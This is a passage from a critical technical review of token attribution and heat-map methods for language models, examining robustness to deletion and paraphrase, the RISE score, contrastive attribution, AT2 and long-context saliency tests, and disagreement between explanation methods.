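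It is therefore still possible to delete most of a prompt without changing the output, and this is easier in some large models than in small ones. This is less clearly a fault than it was in 2018, because a prompt with worked examples repeats its format and instructions many times, so much of it is redundant for a human reader too. These results also cover only the output, not whether people can understand the remaining text or how the remaining tokens' scores change as others are deleted, so they neither support nor undermine the "advertisement" finding.

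### Repeated passages: the theory behind RISE

Deletion is a harsh edit, and prompts in everyday use more often change because a search tool returns the same passage twice or someone rewords an instruction. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studies such edits and proposes a score, RISE, meant to withstand them.

Sengupta and colleagues introduce it with a story about asking the way to a café. Person A says to walk straight for two blocks and turn left. Person B repeats the advice. Person C says to take the second right. The walker turns left, and someone later asks whose advice caused it. Sengupta and colleagues argue that A should get the credit. B should get almost none because B added nothing to A's advice, and C almost none because C's advice doesn't help explain a left turn.

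RISE gives scores to whole units of the context, such as an instruction, a retrieved passage or a turn in a conversation, instead of single tokens. For unit C_i and output T, the score is

RISE(C_i) = I(C_i; T | all other units) / (the sum of the same quantity over all units)

The conditional mutual information I measures, in bits, how much learning C_i reduces uncertainty about T for someone who already knows all the other units. It is never negative, so RISE cannot mark a unit as working against the output.

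Mutual information is an average over many possible prompts, whereas a heat map describes one. Within a single fixed prompt nothing varies, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. For the same reason, an instruction worded identically in every prompt must score zero, however strongly it shapes the output.

Duplicates cause a larger problem. Sengupta and colleagues state as a corollary that if two units are exact duplicates, both score zero. This is correct, because someone who knows one copy learns nothing from the other. But it rules out the answer they want for the café. If B's advice carries the same information as A's, both score zero. If C also scores zero, nobody gets credit for the left turn, and the formula divides zero by a tiny constant they add to avoid division by zero.

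The corollary also contradicts one of their propositions, which says that adding a redundant unit leaves all the original scores unchanged. A small invented example is enough to show this. Suppose that A says "left" or "right" with equal probability, that another passer-by, D, says "one block" or "two blocks" with equal probability, and that the walker obeys both. Each of them supplies one bit of information about the route. Then B arrives and repeats exactly what A said:

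| Unit | RISE score before B speaks | RISE score after B speaks |
|---|---|---|
| A (direction) | 0.5 | 0 |
| B (copy of A) | – | 0 |
| D (distance) | 0.5 | 1 |

B meets the proposition's condition because it adds no information to A and D, and the walker takes the same route. Yet A's credit falls to zero and D's credit doubles. The proposition fails because adding B changes what the formula holds fixed when it scores A. Leave-one-out scoring gives the same zero for "excellent" and "superb".

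The paper's appendix gives a better answer by scoring groups of units. If A and B count as one group, that group and D each supply one bit, so each scores 0.5 whether or not B is included. The user has to decide beforehand which units belong together, which is easy for exact copies but harder for passages that only partly overlap.

### RISE in tests

Sengupta and colleagues tested RISE mainly on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, with questions from SQuAD. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt and compared scores only where the output stayed the same. They used three measures. The first, rank correlation, compares the order of the units before and after the edit, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The second is the overlap between the five highest-scoring units before and after the edit. The third is how much credit splits across copies, where lower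 is better. The perturbation method removes one unit at a time.

| Test | Method | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap | Split across copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated and paraphrased prompts | Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Repeated and paraphrased prompts | Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Repeated and paraphrased prompts | RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Duplicated | RISE | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
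| Paraphrased | RISE | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Reordered | RISE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

The upper and lower halves of the table are hard to reconcile. RISE has by far the least stable ranking in the first comparison, at 0.31, but none of its three values in the breakdown by type of edit is below 0.69. The split across copies falls from 0.50 to a tenth or less. Sengupta and colleagues defend the 0.31 by saying that RISE is supposed to move credit away from copies. That could explain a low correlation, but not why the correlation is more than twice as high elsewhere in the same paper. The first comparison also does not support their claim that RISE suppresses redundancy better than its rivals, because attention did better on that measure.

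Another experiment, on 30 prompts, compared the damage to the answer from removing the two highest-scoring units with the damage from removing the two lowest. The difference in log-probability was 3.79 for RISE, with a standard deviation of 5.48, and −3.15 for attention. Leave-one-out, which removes one unit at a time, also gave 3.79 with the same standard deviation, and it matched RISE to four decimal places on a measure of split credit. RISE has no advantage over leave-one-out on this test, and the agreement is so exact that the two may have been the same calculation.

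In one sample prompt, the perturbation method gave 92% of the importance to the question, while a simplified version of RISE gave the question roughly zero. Sengupta and colleagues count this in favour of RISE, because removing the question disrupts the output whatever the other passages contain. But it is at least as natural to think that an answer depends heavily on the question.

The tests also count every change of score under a constant output as a fault of the explanation. But in the "excellent" and "superb" review, deleting either word makes the model depend on the other, so the remaining word's score should change even if the output does not. Some of the changes in these tests could be of that kind. The remaining evidence is modest. On a small, old model, the rankings from the simplest method changed somewhat under rewording and repetition, with a correlation of 0.81, and the figures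 for RISE are too inconsistent to use.

### Paraphrases and synonyms

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) measures this more directly, using a method that traces unsafe behaviour in a conversation to the turns that contributed to it. The researchers paraphrased each of the user's turns but kept the assistant's turns and the conversation's structure the same. The ranking of the turns changed a great deal, with an average rank correlation of only 0.419 between the scores before and after. The false alarm rate hardly changed. In conversations with no real evidence to find, the method wrongly pointed to some in 26.6% of cases before paraphrasing and 27.0% after. These scores are for whole turns and come from one specialised method, so a token heat map could be more or less stable.

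In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied token scores, but in older and much smaller models: BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, classifiers with 66 to 125 million parameters. They estimated Shapley values for each review in two sets of film reviews, replaced words with dictionary synonyms at a rate of 20%, and estimated the values again. Their Explanation Stability Score (ESS) is the average cosine similarity between the score lists of pairs of reviews with the same label. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated.

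For BERT on short reviews that it had not seen in training, ESS fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 (p = 0.021). That drop of 0.015 is tiny on a scale that runs to 1. The best reason to believe that synonyms have some effect is that ESS fell in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and data split, by 9% to 23%.

However, ESS does not measure how far a review's own heat map moved, because it compares positive reviews with each other and never a review with its own paraphrase. If every map changed completely but in the same way, ESS would stay the same. The formula also matches scores by position, so it compares the third token of one review with the third token of another, although the two may have nothing in common. This probably helps explain why the values are so low even before any word changes.

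The scores may also be noisy. Sakib and colleagues allowed only 100 model evaluations per review and acknowledge that noise in the method carries over to ESS. When they masked the five highest-scoring tokens in BERT's short test reviews, the model's confidence fell by only two percentage points on average. Either the reviews had plenty of redundant evidence or the scores had failed to identify the tokens that mattered. In the second case, a change in the scores after a synonym swap would be weak evidence about the model. Sakib and colleagues also conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust, though its ESS was already close to zero and fell by the largest percentage.

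### Steadier features inside the model

Some researchers who look inside the model report more stability. The nodes of an attribution graph are features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to respond to something recognisable, such as any mention of Texas. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) drew such graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on questions about state capitals, authors, company founders and painters. In an appendix, they test whether the features persist when the prompt is reworded, using five wordings for each of 97 entities, such as a city or a painting.

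Each feature's pattern of activity was consistent across wordings, with a stability above 0.90 in all four subject areas. Features responded most strongly to the same token in 85% to 98% of cases. The sets of features overlapped far more than expected by chance. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set, ranged from 0.29 for paintings to 0.47 for state capitals. Two graphs of equal size with this overlap would share about 44% to 63% of their features.

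The overlap figures are weaker evidence about rewording than they seem. Birardi and Paulo base them on 1,592 pairs, which is exactly the number of ways to pair different entities within the four subject areas. The figures therefore compare, for example, the features for one city with those for another, not the features for two wordings of the same question. For state capitals, overlap also fell from 0.54 in the model's early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, as one would expect if the pairs are similar questions with different answers.

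A model's internal representations of two wordings of one question should start out different and then converge. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In Llama3-8B, the internal effect of asking what emotion a text expresses carried over to three paraphrases of the request, mainly in the deeper layers.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides a better baseline for comparison. It studies models that rate or compare sentences, and traces their circuits, the internal connections that matter most for the rating. After the researchers reworded the instructions, the circuit of Qwen2.5-7B on one task shared 74.9% of its connections with the original. Two circuits traced from two halves of the same data shared only 65% to 70%, and random circuits shared less than 5%. Rewording thus changed the circuit no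 more than a fresh sample of data did. Renaming the field labels, the headings in front of the text in the prompt, had a larger effect, though a human reader would barely notice the change. When the researchers also did this, the overlap fell by another 10 to 25 points, and in the worst case it was no higher than the overlap between circuits for different tasks.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that attribution graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment differed from prompt to prompt at the edges, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

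### Why the two kinds of stability are hard to compare

Feature scores are likely to change less than token scores. A feature can respond to several words with related meanings, so it may stay active when a synonym replaces one of them. The same feature can also be identified in different prompts. If a paraphrase turns "founder" into "the person who started the company", there is no longer a "founder" token to compare, but a feature for founding a company can still appear in both graphs.

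Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that responded to "is" in the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Anyone looking at that prompt alone might have taken it for a detector of the verb, but in other prompts it responded to "the" and "as". All three words came just before "capital", so Birardi and Paulo interpret the feature as one that prepares the model to write "capital", a role it kept when the token it responded to changed.

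Part of the stability also comes from how researchers process the graphs. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes a method that sums each feature's scores over all token positions, because the positions differ between wordings, and then discards features whose effects differ in direction between prompts. This is a sensible way to find what the wordings have in common, but it also makes the results look steadier. A token heat map would look steadier too if it left out every word whose score changed sign.

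The measures also describe different things. The stability above 0.90 that Birardi and Paulo report concerns when a feature is active, while an attribution score measures how much something influences the output. The word "not" is present in both "not bad" and "not good", so it is perfectly stable in the first sense, but its influence reverses. Overlap between sets of features also ignores the size of their influence, except in deciding which features enter the graph. A rank correlation of 0.419 between conversation turns can't be directly compared with a Jaccard overlap of 0.465 between sets of features, because they are on different scales.

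A fair comparison would use one model and one set of reworded prompts, and measure how much features and tokens each influence the same output. It would match tokens by meaning instead of position, for example by adding up the scores for the words in "the person who started the company" and comparing the total with the score for "founder". It would also need a baseline like the one for the judge circuits, so that readers could compare a correlation of 0.4 after a paraphrase with the correlation between two runs on the original prompt.

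## What does a heat map show when the output is a long text?

When a language model writes a long answer, the scores change from one token of the answer to the next, even though the prompt stays the same. The model predicts each token separately, and each prediction has its own map. The input for each prediction also includes everything the model has written so far. A 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer therefore produce 300 maps, with about 345,000 scores in total. A printed heat map shows either one of these maps or a summary of several.

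### Four maps for one idiom

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit*, illustrate this with the prompt "To innovate one should", which a model continues with "think outside the box". Inseq is free software for computing attribution scores while a model generates text. It gives these figures for the four generated words:

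| | think | outside | the | box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "innovate" | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Total score of the idiom's earlier words | – | 0.47 | about 0.8 | over 0.8 |
| Probability of the generated word | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The scores for each generated word add up to about 1, and the other prompt words get what is left. "Innovate" has most of the influence on "think", which the model chooses with a probability of only 0.5. After that, the earlier words of the idiom become the main influence. Once the model has written "think outside the", hardly any word except "box" would fit, whatever the prompt was about.

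The heat map for each output word takes the words already written as given, so it misses influence that passes through them. Suppose that replacing "innovate" with "relax" lowers the probability of "think" from 0.5 to 0.01, but "box" has a probability of 0.99 after "think outside the" with either word. A map for "box" alone would show almost no effect from "innovate", although the model would almost never have reached "box" without it.

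Taking the whole phrase as the target partly fixes this. The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log p(Y | X) = Σ_t log p(y_t | X, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

X is the prompt, Y is the generated passage and y_t is its t-th token. In the invented example, the replacement lowers the log-probability of "think" by 3.9 and leaves the log-probabilities of the other three words unchanged, so "innovate" gets a score of 3.9 for the whole phrase.

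### What gets lost in a total

Many displays average the maps instead. The average score of "innovate" in the Inseq example is 0.375, which is about half its score for "think" and two and a half times its score for "box". Averaging also gives all four output words equal weight, although the model had little choice about the last three.

The longer the answer, the more averaging can hide a prompt word's effect on a single important token. In a hypothetical 100-token answer, a prompt word might score 0.6 for the token that contains the decision and zero for the other 99, for an average of 0.006. A comma in the prompt that scores 0.02 for every token would average 0.02, so it would look more than three times as important. Scores can also cancel out. If the word "cheap" in a product description makes "affordable" more likely in one sentence of a summary and "durable" less likely in another, its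 scores may add up to zero. Adding absolute values avoids this but hides whether each effect was positive or negative.

Different parts of an answer may also rely on different parts of the prompt, or on none of it. Sarti and colleagues asked a small model, StableLM 2 Zephyr with 1.6 billion parameters, a question about Hawaii and gave it passages from Wikipedia. They used PECoRe, a method that finds the generated tokens whose predictions change when the passages are removed, then makes heat maps only for those tokens. When the model referred to the passages, the numbers of the two relevant documents scored high. When it added a remark about the population of other islands, the names of those islands scored high. The passages were not salient for the answer itself, which the model could also give correctly without them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised the answer. An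 average over the whole reply would still have highlighted the passages, and a reader could easily have mistaken them for the source of the answer.

The last test doesn't prove that the model ignored the passages, though. The passages and the model's memory may have been redundant, like "excellent" and "superb" in the same review.

### Comparing a word with an alternative

Even a map for a single token mixes several questions. In "Can you stop the dog from ___", some words make "barking" likely because the sentence needs a verb ending in "-ing", and others because the subject is a dog. Contrastive attribution, which Sarti and colleagues credit to Yin and Neubig (2022), separates these by explaining why the model preferred one token to a named alternative. The target is a difference:

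Δℓ = ℓ(chosen token) − ℓ(alternative)

Here ℓ is the logit, the raw score the model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. If the alternative is "crying", which is just as grammatical, the effects of words that only call for an "-ing" verb largely cancel out. Suppose that removing "stop" lowers both logits by 2, while removing "dog" lowers the logit of "barking" by 3 and that of "crying" by 0.5. The contrastive score is then 0 for "stop" and 2.5 for "dog".

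The same method can reveal a stereotype. In an English-to-Italian translation, Sarti and colleagues compared the masculine "il" with the feminine "la" and found that the noun "manager" was important for the choice of the masculine form. An ordinary heat map for "il" would also have included everything that made a short function word likely at that point.

The drawback is that each alternative produces a different map. Comparing "barking" with "eating" would probably give "dog" a lower score, because dogs do both. A contrastive heat map therefore needs both words in its caption. It also can't explain features the two words share, such as why the model wrote a verb there.

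### Contrastive maps of real errors

An error gives researchers a natural pair of words to compare, the wrong token and the one that would have been right. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied this to four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Model that made the errors | Failures collected | Usable failures (%) | Average input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
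| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8 | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with software tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0 | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7 | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6 | 169 |

For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the output went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates and people checked them. At least two of the four models named exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases on the three benchmarks with published figures. Counting choices up to three tokens apart as agreement raised this to 87% to 89%. But three tokens can matter a lot. In the Inseq example, the score of "innovate" fell from 0.70 to 0.20 within two tokens.

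Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to put the output back on a correct path. This requirement ruled out about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2 and was the main reason so few were usable. The results therefore apply to failures that depend on one identifiable word, not to errors that build up gradually.

Tan and colleagues computed the scores with AttnLRP, which passes the logit difference back through the model layer by layer, dividing it among the internal values that contributed to it. Red tokens favoured the wrong word and blue tokens the right one. In one IFEval case, the prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas, but Qwen3-0.6B put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction should have been blue, but it was blue only in the larger Qwen3-4B. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's error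 underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. The heat map shows such an error as a word with too little colour, which readers can notice only if they already know which word should have had more.

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the input map was enough to reveal the failure in most cases. On MATH, a substantial share of failures remained unexplained even with attribution graphs. In an appendix covering 57 usable failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the input map revealed 34 (60%) and gave no clue to the other 23.

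The tables on agreement between annotators give a rough idea of what the graphs added. The annotators named a failure pattern only if the map or the graph had explained the case, and they did so for 35 of 56 cases: 18 of 21 on IFEval, 12 of 19 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH. By this count, neither display would explain more than a third of the cases, and the graph alone would explain only one or two. These counts come from the first round of labelling, so the final split may differ.

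In that first round, two annotators often disagreed about the labels. They agreed on whether the map, the graph or neither explained a failure in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After they discussed their definitions, they agreed on 88% of a batch of 34 EvalPlus failures.

A graph can show where in the model a decision is made, as one case illustrates. A prompt asked the model to repeat the request and then suggest tonic names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First" instead of opening a bracket. The heat map had strong red on "First" and substantial blue on the bracket tokens, which showed a conflict but not why "First" was favoured by a logit difference of 5.25, or odds of about 190 to 1. The graph showed that the brackets were ahead at layer 16 and that "First" overtook them through large contributions in later layers,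 though it didn't explain why those layers favoured "First".

In one MATH example, the wrong digit came mostly from internal biases, above all from the marker that opens every text. These markers often score very high, so Tan and colleagues leave them grey in the heat maps to keep the other colours visible. That is reasonable for most purposes, but here it hides the main result.

Tan and colleagues also masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures until the model no longer preferred the wrong word. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients, so the AttnLRP scores did identify influential tokens. But the test did not require the model to write the right word, and it included no comparison with masking random tokens.

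Contrastive maps look useful for instruction-following and coding errors in small models, but the yield is modest. If only about a fifth of failures are usable and 60% of those show up in the map, the study demonstrates a visible cause for roughly one failure in eight.

### A sentence as the target: ContextCite and AT2

Contrastive attribution requires knowing which word was wrong. A reader who wants to check a correct-looking answer usually has a broader question, such as which parts of a document led to a particular sentence. ContextCite, a 2024 method, addresses this question much as LIME would, but it scores pieces of the document instead of single words and uses the probability of the sentence as the target. This takes at least 32 extra runs of the model for each answer.

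Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, try to learn the effects of removal once and reuse them. Their method, AT2, relies on attention heads, the parts of each layer that compute their own sets of attention weights. Some heads look mostly at the words that the model is about to use, and others look elsewhere. AT2 gives each head a coefficient and scores a piece of text s as

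score(s) = Σ_heads θ_head × Attn_head(s)

Attn_head(s) is the head's attention to s, averaged over the tokens of the target sentence, and θ_head is the coefficient that determines how much that attention counts. To find the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 training examples, made 32 versions of each with a random half of the text removed, and chose the values that best predicted the resulting changes in probability.

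They tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 400 examples from each dataset. They measured how much the target's log-probability dropped when the five highest-scoring pieces of text were removed, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random sets of pieces. On both measures, AT2 did about as well as fitting a new weighted sum for each answer using many removals, and consistently better than gradients or a simple average of the attention weights. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task being tested.

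In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about an American football player's shortest field goal. One sentence of the answer lists his three field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. AT2 and a fit with 256 removals highlighted words related to that sentence, while average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as it takes to explain 2,000 answers with 32 removals each. After that, a new explanation takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 therefore suits a service that explains thousands of answers, if the service can read the model's attention weights.

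These results show that AT2 predicts the effects of removals well, but it was also trained on removals. Like any weighted sum, it has no separate term for the combined effect of "not" and "bad". Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe its faithfulness only in terms of the effects of removal.

### A password hidden in 10,000 tokens

For long prompts, a heat map can rank the text well but still give a misleading total. In their NeurIPS 2025 paper, *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a short message in a long passage of unrelated text. The message gave the password to the invented "zone of Hagazin" as "Yin", while the surrounding text discussed matters such as taking earplugs to an island off the coast of Maine. The prompt ended by asking for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored every token for its influence on "Yin" and rescaled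 the scores to add up to 1.

They counted the system instructions, the hidden message and the final question as relevant, and everything else as irrelevant. For Mistral-7B, the first two columns of figures below give the percentage of the total score that fell on relevant text. The last two are derived from those percentages and compare the average score of a relevant token with that of an irrelevant one.

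| Method | Score on relevant text, 1,000 tokens (%) | Score on relevant text, 10,000 tokens (%) | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of gradient | 10.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient × input | 13.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 15.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
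| TDD (changes in predicted words) | 13.3 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| AtMan (suppressing attention to a token) | 20.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO (the researchers' own method) | 45.3 | 15.4 | 10.7 | 25.2 |

At 10,000 tokens, the six existing methods put between 94% and 99% of the score on irrelevant text. A prompt of that length contains ten times as much text as a 1,000-token prompt but the same short message, so the message's share of the score would fall steeply even if the methods separated relevant from irrelevant tokens equally well at both lengths. Zhang and colleagues see the result as a collapse in accuracy as prompts grow longer, but on Mistral-7B all six methods separated the two better at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000. Results were less favourable on the older LLaMA-2-7B, where gradient × input did slightly worse at 4,000 tokens than giving every token the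 same score.

A relevant word can therefore stand out in a heat map while nearly all of the total score is spread over thousands of pale tokens. AT2 is likely to produce this pattern, because a transformer normally gives every earlier token at least a little attention. The colours may still help a reader find the password, but a claim such as "94% of the influence came from the essay" would be wrong, or at least unsupported.

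A pruning test by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B questions about the documents. When they used AT2 scores, accuracy was 82.1% with a tenth of the text deleted and 81.2% with half deleted. When they gave every token the same score, accuracy was 59.0% and 45.5%, respectively.

ABO's design gives it an advantage in the password test. It adds a small adjustable amount to the attention that each token receives and searches for the adjustments that make "Yin" most likely, with a penalty for adjusting many tokens. The penalty favours maps with only a few coloured words, which score well on the test. ABO also measures whether more attention to a token would help, rather than how much the token helped in the original run. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ABO's results can vary between runs.

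### Does the filler really have no influence?

The test treats every score on the filler as an error because the passage has nothing to do with the password. Zhang and colleagues infer this from how they constructed the prompt. They confirm that the model gives the right answer, but the filler could still change the probability of that answer, because even unrelated text takes a share of the attention and moves the message further from the question.

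Cohen-Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that irrelevant text can matter. HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, gives a model several passages, of which only two are needed. The model did substantially better with only those two than with the full set, and using AT2 scores to choose which passages to delete also improved its answers. The distracting passages must therefore have influenced some outputs. They may be more distracting than an essay about earplugs, so the effect in the password test could be much smaller.

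The researchers could easily check this by deleting the essay, or replacing it with another of the same length, and recording the probability of "Yin" each time. If the probability stayed at 0.98 throughout, large total scores on the essay would be hard to defend. If it varied between 0.80 and 0.98, some of the score would be justified. Until someone runs this test, the claim that over 90% of the score is misplaced depends on a plausible assumption. The comparison between methods is better supported, because a method that scores "Hagazin" no higher than a comma in the essay is of little use here whatever the test shows.

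The essay is also irrelevant only to this question. If the last line were "What should I take to the island?" and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, "earplugs" would become the answer and the password would become filler. A document's heat map applies only to a given question and a given part of the answer.

This follows from how attention works. For each token it is processing, the model computes a query, a list of numbers, and compares it with a key for every earlier token:

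L_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

L_ij determines how much token i attends to token j. Here q_i is the query for token i, k_j is the stored key for token j, and d is the number of entries in each. The key for "earplugs" stays the same after the model has processed it, but the query changes with every new token. A key of (1, 0) has a dot product of 4 with a query of (4, 0) and 0 with a query of (0, 4).

For the same reason, a program that saves memory by discarding low-scoring tokens may discard some it needs later in the conversation. After answering the password question, it might delete the text about the earplugs, which it would need if the user then asked about packing. The 81.2% accuracy with half the text deleted was obtained using scores computed with the relevant question in view, so it is little evidence of how well the shortened documents would work for other questions.

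### One chain of reasoning out of many

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat these steps as part of the input and score each one's influence on the final answer. The scores can show which step the answer relied on, but the model also wrote the steps and might have written different ones. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to many chains of reasoning, each with its own maps.

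Tan and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they compared 21 IFEval failures with the model's reasoning mode turned off and on. The labels stayed the same in 16 cases. In four, the model generated different text and made its error at a different point, so there was a new pair of words to explain. In the remaining case, the output never ended. Repeated samples from one setting might differ less than these outputs from two settings.

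Zhang and colleagues use a problem about a dance class of 20 students, in which 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The correct share for hip-hop is 60%, but the model overlooked "remaining", took 25% of all 20 students, and answered 55%. A heat map for that answer could show that it depended on the step "25% of 20 is 5", but not whether the model would make this mistake in 2 out of 100 attempts or in 90.

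Deleting the step doesn't reliably measure its importance either. If a later line shows that 4 and 5 students leave 11 for hip-hop, the model can copy the result from there, so the deleted step gets a score near zero. Resampling avoids this problem by cutting the chain at the step and having the model write many new continuations. Suppose the model answers 55% in 95 of 100 continuations that keep the step and in 60 of 100 that start just before it. The step then raises the chance of that answer by 35 percentage points, give or take about 10 for sampling error. The model also makes the mistake often when it has to write the step afresh, since 60 of those continuations still reach 55%. Testing each of 50 steps this way would take thousands of continuations, so the method needs a lot of compute.

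Resampling would also have helped with another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They took 50 mathematics problems that a model had misread, picked out by hand the word it had overlooked in each, and increased the model's attention to that word. They report that the model then solved 45 of the problems. This fits the idea that overlooking a word can cause an error, but they describe no control in which the model tried again without the extra attention. At least two of the five corrected solutions printed in the appendix also give a wrong final answer. In one, about friends ringing a doorbell, the answer is 605 both before and after the correction, but the right answer is 175.

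## Is a shift in the map a fact about the model or about the method?

Suppose that "superb" is dark red on the heat map of one review and almost white on the map of another. The model may depend on the word more in the first review. But the two maps may also use different methods or baselines, which could produce both colours even for a single review. Or the scores may be noisy, and a second run on the first review could turn the word pale there too. The maps look the same in all three cases, but the difference in colour is evidence about the model only in the first.

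The amount of noise to expect depends on the method. Gradient × input returns the same scores every time for a fixed model, input and target, apart from rounding. LIME and sampled Shapley values vary with the altered copies of the input that the program randomly draws. Any score that compares newly generated answers also varies with which answers the model generates.

### When two methods disagree

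Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much the choice of method matters. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them thought that raw values from different methods were not comparable, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. The researchers based their measures on these comparisons. Feature agreement is the share of the top words that two methods have in common, and rank agreement counts only words that both methods put in the same position.

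Their text experiment used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, trained to sort news articles by topic. They explained its predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampled estimate of Shapley values) and four gradient methods. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

Krishna and colleagues read this as disagreement about more than 90% of the top words, which overstates the disagreement. If one method ranks "acting, superb, thin" and another ranks "superb, thin, acting", they pick the same words, but their rank agreement is zero because no word has the same rank in both lists. Still, plain gradients and gradient × input, one of the better-matched pairs, shared only 61% of their top words. Two random selections of 11 words from 44 would share 25% on average.

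Sampling noise can't explain much of this disagreement, because the researchers ran the sampling-based methods until more samples barely changed the scores, or used far more samples than earlier work recommends. The pattern of agreement also suggests that the methods differ because they define importance differently. On a dataset of criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients. Agreement between the two pairs was consistently poor. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the second also multiplies by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

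There is less evidence for large language models. *DMDIntel* (2026) lists the top tokens for a negative sentence and a hateful one in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, ranked two insults highest in the hateful sentence for both models, while integrated gradients did worse at recovering the reference tokens. This comparison only illustrates how the methods can differ, because it covers two sentences and comes from a paper introducing a competing method.

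Even a single method can produce both maps. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline. Suppose the model gives the review "The acting is superb" a 0.9 probability of being positive, and 0.5 when the last word is blank. Then "superb" scores 0.4 against a blank. If "The acting is excellent" also gets 0.9, "superb" scores zero against "excellent", even though the model has not changed.

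Sarpong and Commey therefore suggest some checks before anyone reports that two methods disagree. Both methods should explain the same output and score the same units, because scores for word pieces and for whole words aren't comparable. The methods should also treat missing words the same way and use the same baseline. Each method's result should be close to what it would give with a much larger sample. A difference is a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

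By that standard, the methods Krishna and colleagues compared measure different things, so most of the differences they found are not disagreements. That seems right, but it doesn't help a data scientist who has to show a customer one map. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or offered no way to decide.

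A cruder check tests whether the map depends on the model at all. Sarpong and Commey describe a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and drew the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method for images, failed this test, while plain gradients and integrated gradients passed. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a method can depend on the model and still point to the wrong words.

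### The dispute over attention

In 2019, researchers began to argue about whether attention weights explain a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two expectations. If attention explains an output, the weights should rank words much as other importance scores do, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Most of the models tested were BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top that takes a weighted average of the BiLSTM's outputs.

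They tested the first expectation with Kendall's τ, a form of rank correlation. On long film reviews, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with gradient scores and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup messages, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. Gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

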